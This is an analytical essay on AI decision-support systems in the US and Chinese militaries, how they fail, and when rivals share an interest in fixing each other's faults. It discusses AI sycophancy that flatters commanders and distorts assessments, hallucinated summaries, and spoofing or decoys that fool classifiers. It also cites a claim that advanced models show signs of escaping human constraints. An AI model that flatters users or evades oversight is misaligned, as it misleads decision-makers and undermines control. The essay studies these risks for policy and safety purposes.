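# AI failures that rival militaries both want to avoid, and whether they support technical cooperation

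## How militaries use AI to inform decisions, and how it fails

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in headquarters as well as in drones and missiles. The software used in headquarters is called a decision-support system. It gathers, ranks or interprets information, or proposes options, for a human who decides. That human may be a logistics officer routing fuel trucks or a head of government judging whether a missile launch is only a test. When the software errs, the side using it usually suffers first. In a crisis between nuclear powers the harm can spread, because a false report of an attack endangers both the country that receives it and the country wrongly blamed. The United States and China compete hard over military AI, but scholars in both countries have urged the two governments to talk to each other about failures that both want to avoid.

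*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks that vendors and officials have proposed for AI decision support systems into three groups. Situational awareness includes mapping friendly and enemy forces and spotting unusual ship movements. Planning and execution includes selecting artillery targets and drafting candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action. Prediction ranges from forecasting when an engine will need repair to warning that an enemy is preparing for war. Commanders should trust the output much more for some tasks than for others. The impact point of a ballistic missile follows from physics, but no amount of extra data will remove the uncertainty about what a rival government will do next.

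The clearest American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up target selection. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the system has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis tools, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. One shared tool is easier to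 maintain than ten, but a single fault in it can affect many users at once.

Evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is thinner and comes mostly from its own newspaper and purchasing notices. PLA Daily's *“中军帐”静下来了* (2026), roughly "the commander's tent has gone quiet", describes a reporter's visit to the command hall of an unnamed unit. Software there puts once-separate data on one screen and sends each officer the information relevant to his post and the phase of the mission. When an enemy firing position moved during a simulated drill, the system detected and marked the change, compared it with earlier data and alerted the relevant desks. The commander then pressed a key, and the adjusted plan went directly to front-line units. The newspaper calls the filtering "intelligent" but doesn't describe the technique.

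The purchasing notices show what the PLA wants more than what it has fielded. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It found that the PLA sought decision support for tasks ranging from tracking ships to predicting social unrest abroad, partly to make up for what the PLA sees as weaknesses in its officer corps. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. In January 2026 the PLA also sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with Qwen and DeepSeek, according to *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026), a news agency report on a US congressional inquiry. Qwen and DeepSeek are Chinese families of language models, programs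 that learn from huge amounts of text to generate text.

### One report, from sensor to commander

Zhang, Li and Mao (2026) watched a brigade of the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, train on a simulator that the brigade had upgraded with AI. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战*, their article on AI in combat training, describes a drill in which a message arrived that an unidentified aircraft was closing fast on the core of the missile position at an altitude of 1,000 metres. Operators pulled the related data onto a screen. The commander judged the threat level high and ordered his unit to its top state of readiness. Jamming failed, and the aircraft kept approaching, to five kilometres, then three, then one.

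The exercise planners had made that aircraft hostile. In a real crisis, it might be a drone, an off-course airliner or nothing at all. Suppose the same message passes through a headquarters where AI assists at every stage. This headquarters is a composite, but each stage has a counterpart in a fielded system, an experiment or a purchase request.

In the first step, detection, a radar or camera registers something and a classification model, a program that has learned from labelled examples, labels it. The input may be false because a sensor has malfunctioned or picked up a flock of birds. It may also be false because of spoofing, which means deliberately feeding a sensor or data system false signals so that it reports something untrue. Misclassification is a separate fault in which the signal is genuine but the label is wrong, as when the software marks an airliner as a bomber. *Military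 AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and then misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

Spoofing is harder to notice than jamming, which blocks a signal with interference. During an anti-jamming drill at a command post, the software detected strong interference at one node, switched to a reserve frequency and warned every desk. A good spoof triggers no such warning because the channel appears to be working normally.

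Data fusion, the next step, merges reports from many sources into one picture. Maven does this, and one PLA request asked for "automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location." Fusion is supposed to catch errors, since a second sensor can contradict the first, but it can also make them look more credible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one report in 10,000 concerns a real attack, and that a sensor flags 99 percent of real attacks and 1 percent of everything else. A single flag then means a real attack only about one time in a hundred, because harmless reports are so much more common. A second flag, from an independent sensor of the same quality, raises the chance to about 50 percent, and a third raises it to 99 percent. But if the second and third flags are copies of the first that arrived through other networks, the chance is still 1 percent. Software that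 fails to recognise the copies will calculate 99 percent, even if the only evidence is one misread radar echo.

A language model might then condense the fused picture into a few sentences for the commander. American vendors already market chatbots to military users, and developers have proposed using language models to evaluate intelligence. The characteristic failure of these models is hallucination, a fluent statement that nothing in the input supports. The summary might state that the aircraft "ignored radio warnings" when nobody had sent any. Losing a qualifier is probably just as dangerous. If the classifier's "possibly hostile" becomes "hostile" in the summary, the uncertainty from the first step is lost by the third. The PLA Daily article *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) makes the general point that AI has not eliminated uncertainty from command, and that uncertainty is now present but harder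 to see in every link of the chain.

The fourth step is to propose options. At Fort Irwin in California, the US Army has been trying out COA-GPT (COA stands for "course of action"), experimental software that helps soldiers and leaders plan together in real time (Army Research Laboratory, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, 2026). Chinese researchers have done enough work on the same problem to warrant a literature review, *作战方案智能推荐方法综述* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from the National University of Defense Technology. Software at this step can misjudge escalation. It may misread a rival's move or wrongly predict the rival's response, and so rank a dangerous option as safe. If the summary has already labelled the aircraft hostile, the list may include several ways to shoot it down but not the option of calling the nearest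 air traffic centre.

Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to fit its answer to the user's view even when that view is wrong, can occur whenever an officer converses with the software. A commander who types "confirm that this is the start of the attack" may receive a well-argued confirmation and mistake his own view, repeated back to him, for a second opinion. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that PLA Daily regards sycophancy as a "severe threat" to China's own forces.

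PLA Daily has long insisted that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suspects it may no longer be able to keep that promise. Even a commander who keeps the formal power to decide is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Time pressure makes this worse. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about one every four minutes, day and night. Many staffs shared that load, but the figure gives some idea of how little time a reviewer may have. The software's sycophancy and the user's automation bias can also reinforce each other, when an officer's hunch shapes the machine's answer and he then counts that answer as evidence for the hunch.

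A rule that a human must make the final decision to use force therefore covers only part of the problem. Qi, a scholar at Peking University, argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that AI at the strategic level is "embedded" at many points in large human-machine systems, so governments have to manage these whole systems rather than a few tools.

An armed drone or patrol robot that is allowed to act on its own classifications can take an action that nobody in authority wanted. Errors in detection then lead directly to the use of force, with no summary for a commander to question first.

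### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Whether and how such errors widen a conflict depends on what the people involved intended. Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly intensifies a conflict, for example by sinking a blockading ship because it judges the benefit worth the expected retaliation. Bad software can contribute to deliberate escalation by underestimating that retaliation.

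Inadvertent escalation happens when an intended act crosses a line the actor did not know the other side held. Suppose an air force deliberately bombs a radar that its targeting software lists as ordinary air defence. The rival also uses that radar to watch for nuclear attack, as part of its nuclear command, control and communications (the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces). The rival therefore reads the strike as the first move against its nuclear deterrent.

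Accidental escalation happens when a conflict grows because of an act or malfunction that nobody in authority intended. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an AI-powered weapon on a tense border that misclassifies warning shots as an attack and returns fire.

In the robot example, the machine might instead only recommend return fire. If an officer then agrees, someone in authority did intend the shots, but based on a false picture of events, so the case doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Decision support will probably produce many such mixed cases. The distinction is still useful in practice, because better engineering might have stopped the robot, whereas avoiding the strike on the radar required knowing what the rival values, which debugging can't provide.

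### Test and evaluation

Militaries have an established process, called test and evaluation, for finding out whether a system works and how it fails before an enemy or an accident exposes its faults. Testers write down what the system must do and in what conditions. They test the system in a laboratory and then in the field with real users, diagnose its failures, and give the results to an official who approves it for fielding, restricts its use or sends it back.

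In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, such as one that raises an alarm when an object above a certain speed descends toward a certain zone. A tester can read that rule, try values just above and just below the threshold, and trace a wrong alarm to the line that caused it. For a learned system, engineers supply examples instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit the examples. The resulting system is partly opaque. A tester can see that it classified an airliner as a bomber and still be unable to establish why, or which other airliners it will get wrong.

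Learned systems are also brittle. Their performance can drop sharply outside the conditions they were trained in, sometimes because of changes a human would consider irrelevant. Probasco and colleagues point out in their paper on battlefield oracles that a model that learns to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston will not necessarily find them in Germany or Russia. Testing can make the problem worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a weapon that its makers train on many kinds of terrain but validate only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning fits it more closely to the European test, so it may perform badly in the tropics even though its training data included them. Performance can also drift after deployment, so a system certified last year may no longer perform as it did then.

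Language models are also harder to test because they can be used for so many tasks. A tool that only calculates what a sniper can see from a given rooftop needs only a short list of tests. Vendors have demonstrated assistants that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send orders to unmanned vehicles, all through one chat window. No test plan covers everything a tired officer might type into it, and the conversational interface encourages officers to make requests that were never tested.

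Repeated testing is of limited help. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use. Crises between nuclear powers have been far too rare to provide that many trials, so testers must write scenarios, and a scenario about an adversary's reactions is partly a guess. Military models had this weakness before AI. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found that very few tactical and operational models not based on physics had been adequately validated, and commanders have used such models anyway.

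Neither military seems inclined to wait for long trials before using AI. Maven's user base doubled during a war, and Stanley spoke approvingly of operational users who take the process and "reconstruct it" to improve things, so the workflow in use may differ from the one testers examined. A PLA project with a deadline of three to six months also has little time for long trials.

Both countries therefore face the same unsolved testing problem, and Qi suggests that they might one day attempt "limited and localized sharing of testing and validation practices." He also proposes a channel for quickly establishing whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local, spoofed or spreading. Whether either idea makes sense depends first on which failures harm both sides. An air force that plans to evade a rival's radar does not want that radar's software repaired, but it may badly want the rival's early-warning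 system to recognise a false alarm. It then depends on what cooperation the shared failures would justify, since every test a state shares could also reveal weaknesses for its rival to exploit.

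## When one side's failure also harms its rival

Rivals can both want to avoid the same outcome, even though each usually welcomes faults in the other's equipment. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that pure conflict, in which whatever hurts one side helps the other, is a special case that would arise only in a war of complete extermination. He called most other conflicts mixed-motive games, because the two sides oppose each other over some outcomes and need each other's help to avoid others. A union and an employer disagree about wages, for example, but neither gains from a strike that ruins the firm. For Schelling, winning meant doing well by one's own values rather than finishing ahead of the adversary.

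In his preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister. Strachey had known that enemies could have common interests, but until he read the book he had assumed that those interests were separable from the conflict. In military AI they often aren't, because a single software fault can both endanger a rival and give it a weakness to exploit.

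Schelling found a similar mixture in nuclear forces. A country that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them first, so its weakness also endangers its enemy. He suggested that Americans perhaps shouldn't even want the United States to be the only side with missile submarines that nobody could find.

In *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982), the political scientist Arthur Stein later described a kind of mixed-motive situation he called "dilemmas of common aversions", in which the parties disagree about which outcome is best but agree on at least one they want to avoid. His *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints the article with slight changes, gives the example of two cars that reach a crossing at the same moment. Each driver would like to go first, but neither wants a crash. A rule about who goes first largely enforces itself, because a driver who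 ignores it puts his own car at risk.

Stein contrasts this with dilemmas of common interests, such as arms control, where each side would gain by secretly cheating, so agreements need inspection. Repairing a faulty warning system looks more like the crossing, because a government that has learned its software might start an unwanted war has no reason to secretly restore the fault.

### A test for shared harm

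Neither Schelling nor Stein offers a rule for sorting a rival's faults, but a simple one follows from their reasoning. Suppose that country A discovers a fault in one of country B's systems. If the fault stays, it might start a war that A doesn't want. It would also give A an advantage in a war that began for some other reason. A therefore gains from a repair if

p × L > w × G

Here p is the yearly chance that the fault starts a war, and L is A's loss in that war. On the right side, w is the yearly chance of war from other causes, and G is what A gains in such a war by exploiting the fault. If the left side is larger, the fault is a shared-harm failure, which the rival would, on balance, also prefer to see fixed. If the right side is larger, it is an exploitable failure, which the rival would prefer to leave in place and use.

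Two illustrative cases show how the test works. The numbers are invented, and the gains and losses are in arbitrary units.

In the first case, B's early-warning software sometimes mistakes harmless signals for a nuclear attack. The danger is older than AI. Schelling quotes a press conference at which the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, pointed out that meteors and electronic interference appeared on Soviet radar screens too. If both sides sent up bombers in response and the two fleets detected each other over the Arctic, each would conclude that the other was really attacking. Suppose p is 0.1 percent and L is 10,000, so that A loses an average of 10 units a year from the fault. Suppose also that w is 2 percent and G is 200, because false alarms would distract B's commanders in an ordinary war. A then also gains an average of 4 units a year from the fault, so a repair would leave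 A better off by 6 units a year.

In the second case, the fault is that a cheap decoy can fool the seeker, the sensor that guides B's anti-ship missile to its target. A puts the chance of a stray missile starting a war at only 0.001 percent a year. With the other numbers unchanged, p × L is 0.1 and w × G is still 4, so A buys decoys and doesn't tell B about the fault.

The test can also be written as p/w > G/L. With these numbers, G/L is 2 percent, so A wants the repair whenever the fault is more than 2 percent as likely to start a war as all other causes combined.

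No government could estimate p this precisely, but the test is still useful when p is uncertain. If A thinks that p is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent, the average is about 0.5 percent and p × L is about 50. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that p is 1 percent, even though the fault may well be almost harmless. A should also revise the estimate with experience. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an academic roundtable, lists machine miscalculation, AI-induced accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the possible dangers, and says that the effect of AI on stability may change as people learn more about the systems.

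### When war is close, or someone else can trigger the fault

A's answer can change even if B's software doesn't. The table uses the same values of L and G throughout.

| Case | p | w | p × L | w × G | A prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False nuclear alarm | 0.1% | 2% | 10 | 4 | See it fixed |
| False alarm, war more likely | 0.1% | 10% | 10 | 20 | Leave it |
| False alarm, war more likely and forces on alert | 0.5% | 10% | 50 | 20 | See it fixed |
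| Missile seeker | 0.001% | 2% | 0.1 | 4 | Leave it |
| Missile seeker that a third party can trigger | 0.051% | 2% | 5.1 | 4 | See it fixed |

As war becomes more likely, every weakness in B's forces becomes more valuable to A. In the false-alarm case, if p stays the same, A would rather keep the fault once w exceeds 5 percent. But a crisis probably raises p too, because officers on alert have less time to check a warning and more reason to believe it. Schelling thought the chance of "inadvertent war", a phrase he used for both accidents and misjudgements, was likely to rise in a crisis. If p and w both rise fivefold, A still wants the fault repaired.

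Once a conventional war has begun, w is effectively 100 percent. The relevant probability is then the chance that the fault turns this war into a nuclear one, and L is the extra loss if it does. A would want the repair only if it judged that chance to be above 2 percent. A chance that high seems plausible for a fault in a nuclear warning system whose radars are under attack, and very unlikely for one in a missile seeker. Repairs also take time, and a government may change its mind in a crisis, so two governments that agree about a fault in peacetime would do well to act then.

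Third parties usually make a repair more attractive, because A can choose not to exploit the seeker's flaw in peacetime but can't control what others who find it do. Schelling listed the "catalytic mischief" of an outsider who wants a war among the causes of unintended war. Suppose that a militant group could exploit the flaw during one of B's naval exercises and draw a missile onto one of A's ships. If A puts the yearly chance of a war starting this way at 0.05 percent, it will want B to fix a flaw that it had planned to exploit.

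### Applying the test to AI failures

You usually can't tell from a failure's name which group it belongs to. If B's targeting software misclassifies decoys as tanks, A will want to build more decoys. But A should want the same kind of error fixed if it makes B's warning system mistake a satellite launch for an attack. The patrol robot's misreading of warning shots is also mostly a shared harm, although L is smaller because most border incidents don't become wars.

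It also matters whether A can trigger the fault at will. A can use a decoy whenever it chooses, but a hallucinated sentence in an intelligence summary appears more or less at random, and A may never know it happened, so G is low. If the summary goes to someone deciding whether to launch an attack, p may be high enough to make the hallucination a shared-harm failure. Fusion software that fails to recognise copies of one report is easier to exploit, since an enemy has to plant only one false signal. In a nuclear warning system, an outsider could also plant that signal.

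If B's software misjudges escalation, the direction of the error matters to A. If the software underestimates A's willingness to fight, B is more likely to attack, so A would want B to correct it. Overestimating A's willingness to fight may deter B, which benefits A. But if the software also convinces B that A is about to strike, B may strike first.

Spoofing is harder to cooperate on because each side wants to be able to do it. Schelling listed "spoofing and harassing tactics" among the ways to make a limited war feel less controllable and so put pressure on an enemy. Rivals are therefore unlikely to give each other a general defense against spoofing. They might still agree not to interfere with each other's nuclear warning sensors, or to make those sensors harder to fool. Agreement would be more difficult for radars that watch for both ordinary aircraft and nuclear missiles, because both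 p and G are high and A would have to give up a real military advantage to become safer.

Automation bias has no fixed place in this scheme because it compounds whatever error the software has already made, so it tends to raise both p and G.

### Sycophancy in a rival leader's adviser

Before a war, A has good reason to worry about a sycophantic AI adviser on B's side. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a journal issue on AI and the decision to go to war. Suppose B's leader already leans towards attacking A and asks his AI adviser whether the campaign will be short. If its agreement raises the yearly chance of an attack by half a percentage point, and A would lose 2,000 units in the resulting conventional war, then p × L is 10. This is greater than w × G, which is still 4, so the fault is a shared-harm failure.

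Once fighting starts, the same sycophancy is useful to A, because one of B's commanders who hears from his AI that his failing offensive is going well may keep sending troops into it. A would worry again if B's leader were losing and asked the AI whether a single nuclear strike would make A give in. The effect also depends on the leader's temperament, since a sycophantic adviser may make a cautious leader more cautious.

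*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI can worsen the information that autocrats receive. In a democracy, voters, journalists and protesters help the government learn whether its policies are working, and people harmed by a biased algorithm have some chance of getting it changed. Autocrats suppress many of these sources and rely on figures that officials have reasons to falsify. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Wuhan authorities kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings were over.

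Farrell and colleagues think that machine learning only partly gives autocrats what it seems to offer, which is a way to know what is happening without elections or a free press. The leader's ideology affects what officials build the system to optimise and how they interpret its results, so the results tend to reflect his prejudices. When officials act on those results, they produce new data with the same bias. For example, if police search mainly among people whom the state already suspects, the arrest records will seem to confirm the suspicion.

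*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* describes a related process that doesn't need AI. In its model of dictatorship, repression makes losing power worse for the dictator. He therefore cares more about loyalty and less about competence when he chooses subordinates, which makes serious mistakes more likely. Such a ruler may well put loyalty ahead of competence when he chooses software too.

The argument that AI could cause war still rests mostly on analogy. *Spirals of Delusion* mentions Vladimir Putin's apparent misjudgement of Ukrainian morale and of his own army, but doesn't attribute that mistake to AI. Its main examples concern domestic statistics and surveillance. Chatbots arguably fit its theory better than the systems it discusses, because they respond directly to what a user seems to believe. Marcus, in *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*,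 reports a Princeton study that found this effect and warns that anyone who uses a chatbot is at risk, which would include elected leaders. AI might also help an autocrat, because software could report a defeat that a general would hide out of fear for his career, provided that the regime lets engineers build it that way.

If Farrell and colleagues are right, p is higher when the rival is an autocracy, and A has more reason to want a repair. The repair may also be harder to arrange, because a less sycophantic adviser will sometimes contradict the leader. PLA Daily's warnings about sycophancy are mildly encouraging, since they suggest that the Chinese military can at least discuss the problem in public.

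### Leverage from a shared danger

Some states may want to keep a danger that also threatens them. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that the state creating it doesn't completely control. He compared it to two people in a boat. One can't believably threaten to drown them both unless the other rows, but he may get the other to row by rocking the boat so that it might tip over. Schelling warned that putting "too much safety" into a threat can weaken it. A state could use unreliable software in a similar way. If state A fears that state B's coastal defences might overreact, A may keep its ships further away, which gives B a reason not to fix the defences.

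This works only if the other side can reduce the danger by giving way. An alarm that mistakes birds for missiles on a quiet morning puts no pressure on anybody. Schelling's own mathematics points the same way. Let π be the chance that disaster follows if the rival defies a threat, and let a × π be the chance that it happens even though the rival complies. If compliance is worth 1 to the side making the threat and disaster costs it Y, the expected value of a threat that persuades the rival is

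1 − aπ(1 + Y)

Suppose that π is 10 percent and Y is 9. The threat is worth 0.5 if a is 0.5, and 0.9 if better engineering cuts a to 0.1. Schelling's comparison is to a watchdog that sometimes bites people walking past. Even an owner who wants to frighten burglars would prefer a dog that leaves passers-by alone.

A weaker state that expects to lose a conventional war might deliberately keep a fault that becomes dangerous only under provocation, in order to deter its rival. But the fault would deter the rival only if the rival knew about it, and Schelling pointed out that governments don't like to advertise their own failings. The brinkmanship objection is therefore plausible for some known dangers that arise only in a crisis, but it gives little reason to preserve ordinary bugs.

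### Safer systems and bolder use

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, which is called risk compensation. B may provoke more crises if it trusts its repaired warning system. The same concern applies to older devices such as permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Even a small effect could matter. In the false-alarm case, the repair was worth 6 units a year to A. Suppose that an ordinary war does A 2,000 units of harm once the fault is gone. If B's new confidence raises the yearly chance of that war from 2 percent to 2.3 percent, A loses an average of 6 units a year, which cancels the whole benefit. A would find such a small change very hard to predict.

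The objection assumes that B had been holding back because it knew its system was unreliable. If B already trusted the faulty system, the fault wasn't restraining it, and learning about the fault might make it more careful. The effect also depends heavily on what the repair changes. A more accurate missile may well encourage a government to use force, while a planning tool that shows its uncertainty, or no longer simply agrees with its user, should usually discourage it. Rivals who worry about risk compensation therefore have reason to start by fixing faults that produce false confidence and to be more careful about improving weapons.

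### Who bears the cost

Two governments can agree that a false nuclear alarm would be terrible and still argue for years about who should prevent it. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue that fear of extreme outcomes can create political support for cooperation. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought it was easier to protect humanity by identifying evils to avoid than goods to pursue. But they observe that Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would give the other an advantage.

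The false-alarm case shows how the two countries could disagree over paying for a repair. Suppose that B would lose as much as A in a nuclear war, and that B loses 200 units whenever A exploits the fault in a conventional war. The repair is then worth 6 units a year to A and 14 to B, which escapes both dangers. If it costs less than 14, B should pay for it alone. A only has to tell B about the fault, though this may reveal how A found out. If the repair costs 16, B won't pay the whole bill, although the two countries together would gain 20. If A pays between 2 and 6 and B pays the rest, at least one country is better off and neither is worse off, but the calculation doesn't determine which split they should choose.

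Safeguards can put a side at a military disadvantage as well as cost it money. A might ask B to wait for a second sensor to confirm every warning, which would take minutes that B may not have in a real attack. B might answer that A should keep its bombers further from the border. Stein saw the same difficulty in traffic, where a rule that Cadillacs go first and Volkswagens wait would prevent crashes but always favor the Cadillac drivers, which he called "coordination for the powerful." Giving way to the car on the right spreads the waiting more fairly. Rivals could likewise require the same checks of both sides, although these would still be a greater burden on a country whose enemy's missiles are closer.

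Stein also noted that a government that cares only about the gap between its own position and its enemy's has no common aversions with that enemy. In the false-alarm case, the repair would help B by 8 units more than it helps A, so such a government in A would refuse it, even though the repair makes A safer. It would also be indifferent to a nuclear war in which both countries each lost 10,000 units. Few leaders are likely to think this way consistently, but many may do so about smaller, more survivable losses. Cooperation should be easiest on failures so destructive that being slightly ahead afterwards would matter very little.

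## What military and official writings say about AI failure

Two governments can cooperate to prevent a failure only if both know that it could happen to them. Militaries rarely publish their test results, so the best open evidence of what they know is their other publications. The main Chinese source is PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA. The US sources include binding rules, official statements, and a large critical literature by scholars and officers.

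### An adviser that agrees with its commander

The clearest Chinese warning is the PLA Daily article on sycophancy of 9 June 2026, which Liu reported the next day. It attributes the problem to developers training language models partly on human feedback, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model can therefore learn to cater to its user, even by endorsing blatant errors. Its agreement strengthens the user's prejudices and produces what PLA Daily calls "information cocoons", the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for settings in which people hear only what they have chosen to hear. The model then distorts its assessment and ignores the alternatives, which validates a choice the officer had already made.

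PLA Daily applies this argument to command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming. Failures in all three together could be worse than a failure in any one. Suppose an operations chief believes that an enemy brigade won't fight. An intelligence assistant finds him evidence for this, a wargame that uses the assessment as an input predicts a quick victory, and a planning assistant cites the wargame. He now has three outputs that seem to support his hunch independently, but all of them are based on it.

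The PLA Daily article expects flattery by AI to cause more tactical and strategic miscalculation, more losses and more collateral damage, and it presents all of this as a danger to the PLA's own operations. The list looks more mixed from Washington, since flattery can lose China a battle as easily as it can start a war that neither country wants. The article is in effect using one name for a failure that harms both countries and a failure that the United States could exploit.

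The concern also appears outside China. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) summarises work by Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the institute in The Hague, who examined "bootlicking" by military AI assistants ten months before the PLA Daily article. He proposes better design and better training for the soldiers who use them. The Dutch army was then developing its own assistant, DefGPT. PLA Daily may have been joining an international discussion, but it chose to describe the problem as a "severe threat" to Chinese forces.

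### Bad data, decoys and overconfidence

PLA Daily has a longer record of writing about bad data. Lim, a professor of international relations in Tokyo, used keywords to search about 57,000 of the newspaper's articles on AI, command or party control, from January 2018 to June 2026. About 340 of them linked AI to training data, data quality, sampling or data governance, with nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Some are quite technical, including one that warns that a model with skewed training data may direct fire at secondary targets. Others describe a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a system with a narrow training set does well in evaluation but is not much use. American researchers worry about the same fault, and give the hypothetical example of a weapon that its makers have tuned to pass tests in temperate Europe.

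The newspaper also writes about people who falsify data, and its phrase for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article that connects false reporting inside the PLA to the AI that would learn from it. Purges had left only two members on a commission that normally has seven, and an officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a strong incentive to report that his unit is ready even if it isn't. If decision-support software takes in such reports, it will repeat the exaggeration in output that looks precise. Systems that rely mainly on sensors, such as those for tracking submarines, are much less exposed to this problem.

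China's leaders know that units misreport. Disciplinary regulations that the commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", but they don't mention the effect on AI. Lim suggests that perhaps nobody in the PLA has made the connection, or perhaps nobody is allowed to print it, since it would mean blaming Xi Jinping's own campaign. Foreign writers are free to make related criticisms. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argues that Chinese subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders.

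An inflated readiness report could be very dangerous for the United States, because it might persuade Xi that he would win a war quickly. But technical cooperation would do little to prevent this. The software would be processing its inputs correctly, so it could pass any test the two countries designed together.

Chinese writing about deception mostly concerns the enemy's AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground. The Blue Force appeared to have wiped out the Red Force's artillery, but the exercise controllers then revealed that the Blue Force had fallen into a trap. The article reports that the PLA is preparing for battles in which each side uses AI to try to distort what the other side's AI perceives. An officer who plans to fool an American classifier presumably knows that someone could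 fool his own, but he has no reason to help the Americans fix theirs. A military's awareness of a failure is therefore weak evidence that it wants to cooperate on preventing it.

PLA Daily has also published conflicting views on how far to trust the software. In June 2026 it carried an article by Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao on "precise command", the use of detailed data to control forces closely. They warned that treating precision as absolute could lead to misjudgement and rigid tactics. They argued that more data doesn't necessarily clear the fog of war and may create new kinds of fog, so commanders must still practise deciding with incomplete information. They also thought that commanders with a very detailed picture might interfere too much and stifle their subordinates' initiative.

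In November the newspaper ran a far more enthusiastic article by Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng. It describes software that rates the reliability of incoming information, removes what it classes as noise, ranks the rest and finds correlations that people can't see. The software could even work out an enemy commander's habits from intercepted communications. This would free the human from routine work to concentrate on strategy and values. But commanders would never see what the software removed, so they would struggle to tell a good filter from an information cocoon. Nine days later PLA Daily again insisted that human judgement is irreplaceable in war, because only people can grasp a complex situation, weigh values and bear final responsibility.

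These positions are compatible in principle, since a human can make the final decision even if a machine prepares everything it is based on. But they suggest that the PLA has no settled view of how much checking the human should do. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel writing in an American military journal, raises the possibility that the optimists are winning. Takagi notes that the PLA's recent reforms have focused on "intelligentization", its term for building its forces around AI.

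### What the Chinese government says

Chinese officials use broader terms than the newspaper's contributors. In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations arms-control conference. In it, China asked states to make the technology more reliable and controllable, to get better at assessing its safety, and to keep weapons under human control so that people could suspend them at any time. China also warned that military AI could aggravate strategic miscalculation, damage trust between states and escalate conflicts. No official Chinese text of the period came closer to describing shared harm. But China named none of its own systems and no particular technical fault, and its appeal to major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" was an obvious criticism of the United States.

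Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, was more direct in March 2026. A reporter had asked him about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of commercial AI and American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang answered that unrestricted military use gives AI too much influence over decisions about war and gives algorithms power over life and death. He called for human primacy and for preventing the technology from running out of control. His concern may well be sincere, but he was criticising American conduct, which China could do without giving anything up.

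The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further that November in an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could threaten human survival. The essay is significant because of the journal's standing, but it is about controlling very capable models. Even a simple warning system can start a war by mistaking a flock of birds for a missile.

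### American rules and American enthusiasm

The United States has put some of its worries into a binding rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. The directive defines a failure as a loss of intended function and lists many possible causes, including human error, software faults, cyberattack, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations. Developers must show through realistic testing that a weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for input. The operator must also be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off.

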